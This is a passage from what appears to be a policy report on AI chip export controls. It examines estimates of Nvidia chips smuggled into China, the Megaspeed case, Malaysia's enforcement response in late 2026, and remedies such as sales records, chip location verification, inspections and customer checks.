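Hosts may doubt that US policy will last. Washington published country caps in January 2025, dropped them in May, allowed H200 sales to China the following winter, and closed the rental route in November 2026. BIS issued the rental rule without first asking for comments, and announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, points out that the rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation. Lawyers had long expected such a rule, so the scandal probably affected when it was issued more than whether it was issued.

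Frequent policy changes weaken a threat because a host can wait for a cut-off to be reversed. In the earlier example, a host does better by staying out if it puts the risk of a cut-off below 44 per cent. Suppose it sees a 60 per cent chance that Washington will carry out the threat, and a 50 per cent chance that the cut-off will then last long enough to hurt. The combined risk is 30 per cent, so the host stays out. If it were sure that a cut-off would last, the risk would be 60 per cent and it would join. A law passed by Congress, or matching rules in several supplier states, would make a cut-off more likely to last without a harsher threat.

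### What to watch in 2027

The earliest evidence will come with the 17 February 2027 deadline. BIS reviews licence applications under the remote-access rule case by case, so it could approve most existing Chinese tenants and gain a register of them, or refuse most and push them out. Outsiders could tell which had happened if BIS published the number of applications, approvals and refusals by host country. Few applications from a country with many Chinese tenants would suggest that operators there did not take the threat seriously.

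The memory in Huawei's next chips will show whether the chokepoints are working. Specialist firms already take Ascend chips apart to see who made each component. Epoch AI's estimate of about 1 per cent, together with 2.5-fold growth at Nvidia, implies that Chinese HBM will supply roughly 570,000 H100-equivalents in 2027, or a little over a million chips as fast as the Ascend 950. If teardowns and sales figures indicate several times that number, the Dutch, Japanese and Korean controls are delaying China less than analysts think.

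A working Huawei cluster outside China would be better evidence about the chip-supplying states' leverage than another forecast. On paper, about 7,500 Ascend 950s would match 3,700 H100s, enough for a 10^25 FLOP training run in 90 days. A cluster that size would be large enough to appear in Chinese export records or the host country's electricity data, unless somebody mislabelled the shipment.

A sharp fall in the price of renting Nvidia chips would test how much the present leverage depends on scarcity. Other hosts will have reason to believe Washington's next threat if it still refuses sales to a host that tolerates evasion, but if it relaxes the licence rules, they will learn that they can outlast the restrictions by waiting for a glut.

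## What enforcement has shown so far: diverted chips and missing customer records

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the longest test so far of placing conditions on chip sales. Chinese companies cannot openly buy the best chips, but smugglers have brought in large numbers of them. Several suspected smuggling routes run through Malaysia, whose government still does not know who imports Nvidia's chips.

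### How many chips reached China

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and roughly a third of the compute in China. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on sales of smuggled chips in China.

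The first method starts from allegations in indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China (about 141,000 H100-equivalents). The other involves Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company (about 111,000). Epoch AI reduces each figure to allow for false or overstated claims, then scales up the total to allow for undiscovered smuggling.

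The result depends heavily on the adjustment for undetected smuggling. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. If investigators and journalists find a quarter of all smuggling, which is roughly Epoch AI's central guess, the true total is 600,000. If they find a tenth, it is 1.5 million, and if they find 80 per cent, it is about 190,000. Epoch AI bases its central guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives the upper end of its range as 80 per cent in the main text but 60 per cent in a footnote. This method gives a median of about 530,000.

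The second method estimates sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is about 700,000, and the range extends further above it than below.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the allegations because some of them include specific quantities. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only if the two methods make unrelated errors. Both rely on the same newspaper investigations, and several dealers appear in both sets of evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

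*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000, but the earlier estimate offers it less support than the similar figures suggest, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from Grunewald and Fist. Measured in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate triples from 159,000 in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because smugglers switched to newer chips.

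The width of the estimate's range matters more than its median for a treaty that limits training. The upper and lower ends differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than three times the minimum needed for a frontier training run in late 2026. Many of the chips must be scattered, since some dealers sell only dozens a month, but other governments could not tell from this estimate whether enough for such a run were in one place.

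### What trade records add

Customs data offer a check that does not depend on informants. Juniewicz compared the $3.8 billion of server imports that China recorded from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 with the $0.6 billion of exports that Malaysia recorded. The difference would pay for at most about 130,000 H100s, a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

Smuggling would explain why the mismatch runs in this direction. The importer breaks no Chinese law and can declare the servers honestly on arrival, while the exporter has a strong reason to hide them from Malaysian customs. But the mismatch could also have innocent causes. Customs offices usually record imports by the country that made the goods, and exports by the last destination known when the goods leave. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a dealer in Singapore who later sells it to China, China records it as an import from Malaysia,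 while Malaysia records it as an export to Singapore. Many servers also contain no AI chips. The mismatch is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't reliably measure how much smuggling there was.

C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 per H100, that would be about 540 chips. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, most of them for buyers with ties to the government and the defence industry.

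Those 600 or so chips are about a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips named in the documents and the purchase records covered only about half a year. That is plausible, but it also means the evidence for large-scale smuggling comes mostly from a few big cases that no court has yet decided and from assumptions about undetected cases.

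### Megaspeed: what is known and what is alleged

Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed has imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware since its founding in 2023, including at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia catalogued servers at the company's sites equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The smuggling allegation rests largely on the difference of about 50,000 chips.

That difference is a gap between two counts, and nobody has publicly traced the missing chips to China. Some could have been in storage, in transit, or sold lawfully to another buyer. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. If Megaspeed did nothing wrong, the alleged total falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000.

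The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix ran chips in Johor for Alibaba. This was separate from diversion because the chips stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba used them from abroad, which US rules generally allowed before November 2026. Megaspeed could also have diverted chips, but not the same ones at the same time.

C4ADS also examined who owns Megaspeed and found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Its investigators specialise in this work and had company records from several countries, but they could not reach a firmer conclusion in public. A data-centre operator in Johor must now answer the same question about every large customer before signing a contract.

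On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, and it will normally refuse licences to supply them. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not state that any diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

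Megaspeed almost certainly received most of the missing chips while US officials were already investigating it, which is a problem for anyone who relies on chip supply as leverage. The investigation began in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that 80 per cent of the missing chips are B200s, which Nvidia launched only at the end of that year.

### Malaysia, October to December 2026

By March 2025, the United States was asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that arrived there, Malaysia's trade minister at the time told the Financial Times in an interview relayed by Fortune (2025). Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to submit a form at least 30 days before they export high-performance US chips or move them through the country. The form must state the chip model, destination, end user and intended use.

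On 15 October 2026, customs officers inspected a warehouse in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.1 million. The paperwork described them as electronic components. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that customs suspects the shipper planned to send them to another Asian country without a permit. Officials have not named the chips' maker, the sender, the buyer or the countries involved, and had made no arrests when they announced the seizure on 28 October.

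Customs linked the shipment to four earlier cases in 2026 and valued the goods in all five at more than RM100 million, or about $24 million. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025, smugglers would move that much compute to China in roughly a day. The comparison is loose, because nobody has said that these servers were going to China, and a seizure may deter other smugglers.

Malaysia has no equivalent control on imports. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. A day later his ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether the company had re-exported any chips. According to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026), the ministry said that Speedmatrix brought its own servers and chips into the country and that importing AI chips does not require a permit. It added that Malaysia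 does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account.

The monitoring law that ministers are considering would fill part of the gap. But *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* describes the disclosures as a requirement for applicants planning to build a data centre. If the requirement applies only to them, it would not cover chips that companies bring into the 55 or so centres already running.

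Within a day of the US blacklisting, on 24 November, the Malaysian ministry announced a notice advising every data-centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. Some later reports called the notice an order, but the ministry used the word "advising".

The United States had listed three of the seven companies under Malaysia, but the ministry recognised only two. It said it had no record of the third, PT Megaspeed International, as a company or a data-centre tenant in the country. Tan (2026) describes the company as an Indonesian subsidiary in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Either US officials knew of a presence in Malaysia that the ministry was unaware of, or they listed the company under the wrong country.

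On 30 November Johari urged Nvidia to be more open about its buyers (Free Malaysia Today, *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed*, 2026). The next day he asked the United States for the importers' names, telling parliament that Malaysia could hardly enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips" (The News International). By 3 December DayOne, one of the two companies that manage most of Johor's data-centre capacity, had dropped Speedmatrix because of the US listing (Malaysiakini, *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*, 2026).

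### A willing host that cannot see its market

Malaysia responded quickly when another government gave it names, but it has not publicly named any importer or tenant that it found through its own records. If a coalition admitted Malaysia because of a new law, the coverage gap would shrink on paper by Malaysia's share of the world's compute, but the coalition would gain little until Malaysia knew which companies had chips and could check what they reported.

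Most of the missing information already exists, but private companies and another government hold it. Nvidia knows its direct buyers, and it had counted Megaspeed's servers. DayOne knew that Speedmatrix was its tenant. Only Speedmatrix would necessarily have known who was using the chips. Malaysia could collect records like Nvidia's and DayOne's fairly cheaply by requiring a permit to import advanced chips and asking landlords to list their large tenants. To learn who was using the chips, it would need to require that information from providers such as Speedmatrix.

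Johari also has a reason to describe the problem as a shortage of American data. It makes Washington responsible for the next step, and a government that wants to keep Chinese investors may be in no hurry to create its own register. His request is still reasonable, because without a list of buyers, an official visiting a data centre can't tell whether any chips are missing.

Speedmatrix's landlord, DayOne, did more than any other company to remove it, and DayOne depends on US chips for much of its business. That supports the view that suppliers can enforce their conditions through private companies even where the host state has no law requiring it. But DayOne acted only after the listing was public. Customer checks are supposed to identify a doubtful tenant before the contract is signed, when neither the US nor the Malaysian government has named it.

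### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Smuggling is only a partial guide to how well customer checks would work, because a developer who wants to avoid giving its name can move to a provider in a country outside the coalition and rent chips that were shipped there legally. Nobody has to lie to customs, so seizures and mismatched trade records wouldn't reveal these rentals. Epoch AI leaves them out of its smuggling estimate.

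Chinese companies can get the best chips either by smuggling them in or by renting them abroad, so making one harder makes the other more attractive. The November 2026 rule, which restricts large rentals, therefore makes smuggling more attractive. By the highest estimate, Chinese companies rent nearly 570,000 H100-equivalents abroad, which smugglers would need about 14 months to replace at their 2025 pace. The rule could therefore reduce Chinese companies' access to compute for a year or more even if all of them turned to smuggling.

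Some evidence suggests that smugglers respond to new restrictions on sales. After Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips had reached China illegally by July. There is no evidence yet that smugglers respond to restrictions on renting chips, but prices could provide some. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in 2024 and took only weeks to arrive. If Chinese buyers pay a much higher premium in 2027, customers who used to rent may be competing for smuggled chips.

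A coalition whose checks apply to everyone would face a different problem from the United States today. A British or Indian developer could avoid those checks without smugglers, by renting computing power or lawfully buying chips in a country outside the coalition. For such a coalition, the lesson of the smuggling cases is mostly about records. Megaspeed's ownership was hard to trace, and the airport cargo's paperwork was allegedly false. Customers could use both methods to hide from a KYC scheme.

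### What each remedy would reveal

The Megaspeed case shows how differently the proposed remedies would work. This table takes each on its own.

| Remedy | What it would show about Megaspeed | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records shared with the host | That it bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and when | Where the chips are now, and who rents them |
| Chips that report their location | How many can prove that they are outside China | Who rents them |
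| Inspections | That about 86,000 were installed when inspectors came | Where the others are, and who rents the 86,000 |
| Customer checks by the provider | Who rents the installed chips, including Alibaba if the press report is right | Whether any chips have left |

Sales records would give Malaysia the list Johari wants. Grunewald and Fist suggested in 2025 that BIS require a notification for every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, which it could do under existing powers. Since November, US companies that bring chips to Malaysia without a licence have had to file monthly reports, so Washington will soon hold much of this information, though it would still have to agree to share it. Chip sellers may object because the list would reveal their best customers, and The News International reports that Malaysia is considering a public registry. A confidential register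 for customs officers would meet the same need.

Officials would learn the most about smuggling from location reports. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The chip therefore can't be in mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be congested. Officials would get a list of chips whose owners had not yet shown where the chips were.

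Such a list would help replace the weakest number in the smuggling estimate, the share of undiscovered cases. Grunewald and Fist proposed that BIS make periodic proof of location a condition of importing chips. This would probably leave out many of the millions of chips already sold.

Inspectors can count chips, but they need something to compare the count with. Nvidia's figure of 86,000 became important only when Bloomberg's reporters compared it with the import records. Malaysia's trade ministry made routine visits to data centres that Speedmatrix occupied and later stressed that a visit did not mean it had cleared the company. Without sales records, the ministry's inspectors may have had no way to know how many chips to look for.

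Staff are also scarce. In mid-2025 BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia, according to Grunewald and Fist. Each officer would have to visit about nine sites to cover Malaysia's operating data centres once. The bureau's budget was $191 million, less than the combined value of two smuggled orders that journalists had documented ($120 million and $103 million). Inspections therefore work best as a follow-up, after records or location reports identify a site.

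Only checks by the provider would reveal who rents the chips. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* proposed in June 2025 that Malaysia extend its strategic trade law, or write a new one, to cover AI training on rented servers and require data-centre operators to verify their clients. If Egan and Heim were right that only a handful of customers would exceed a high threshold, adding those customers' names to the disclosures now under discussion would take little extra paperwork. Malaysia would also have to ask Chinese tenants for this information, which its ministers have not yet promised to do.
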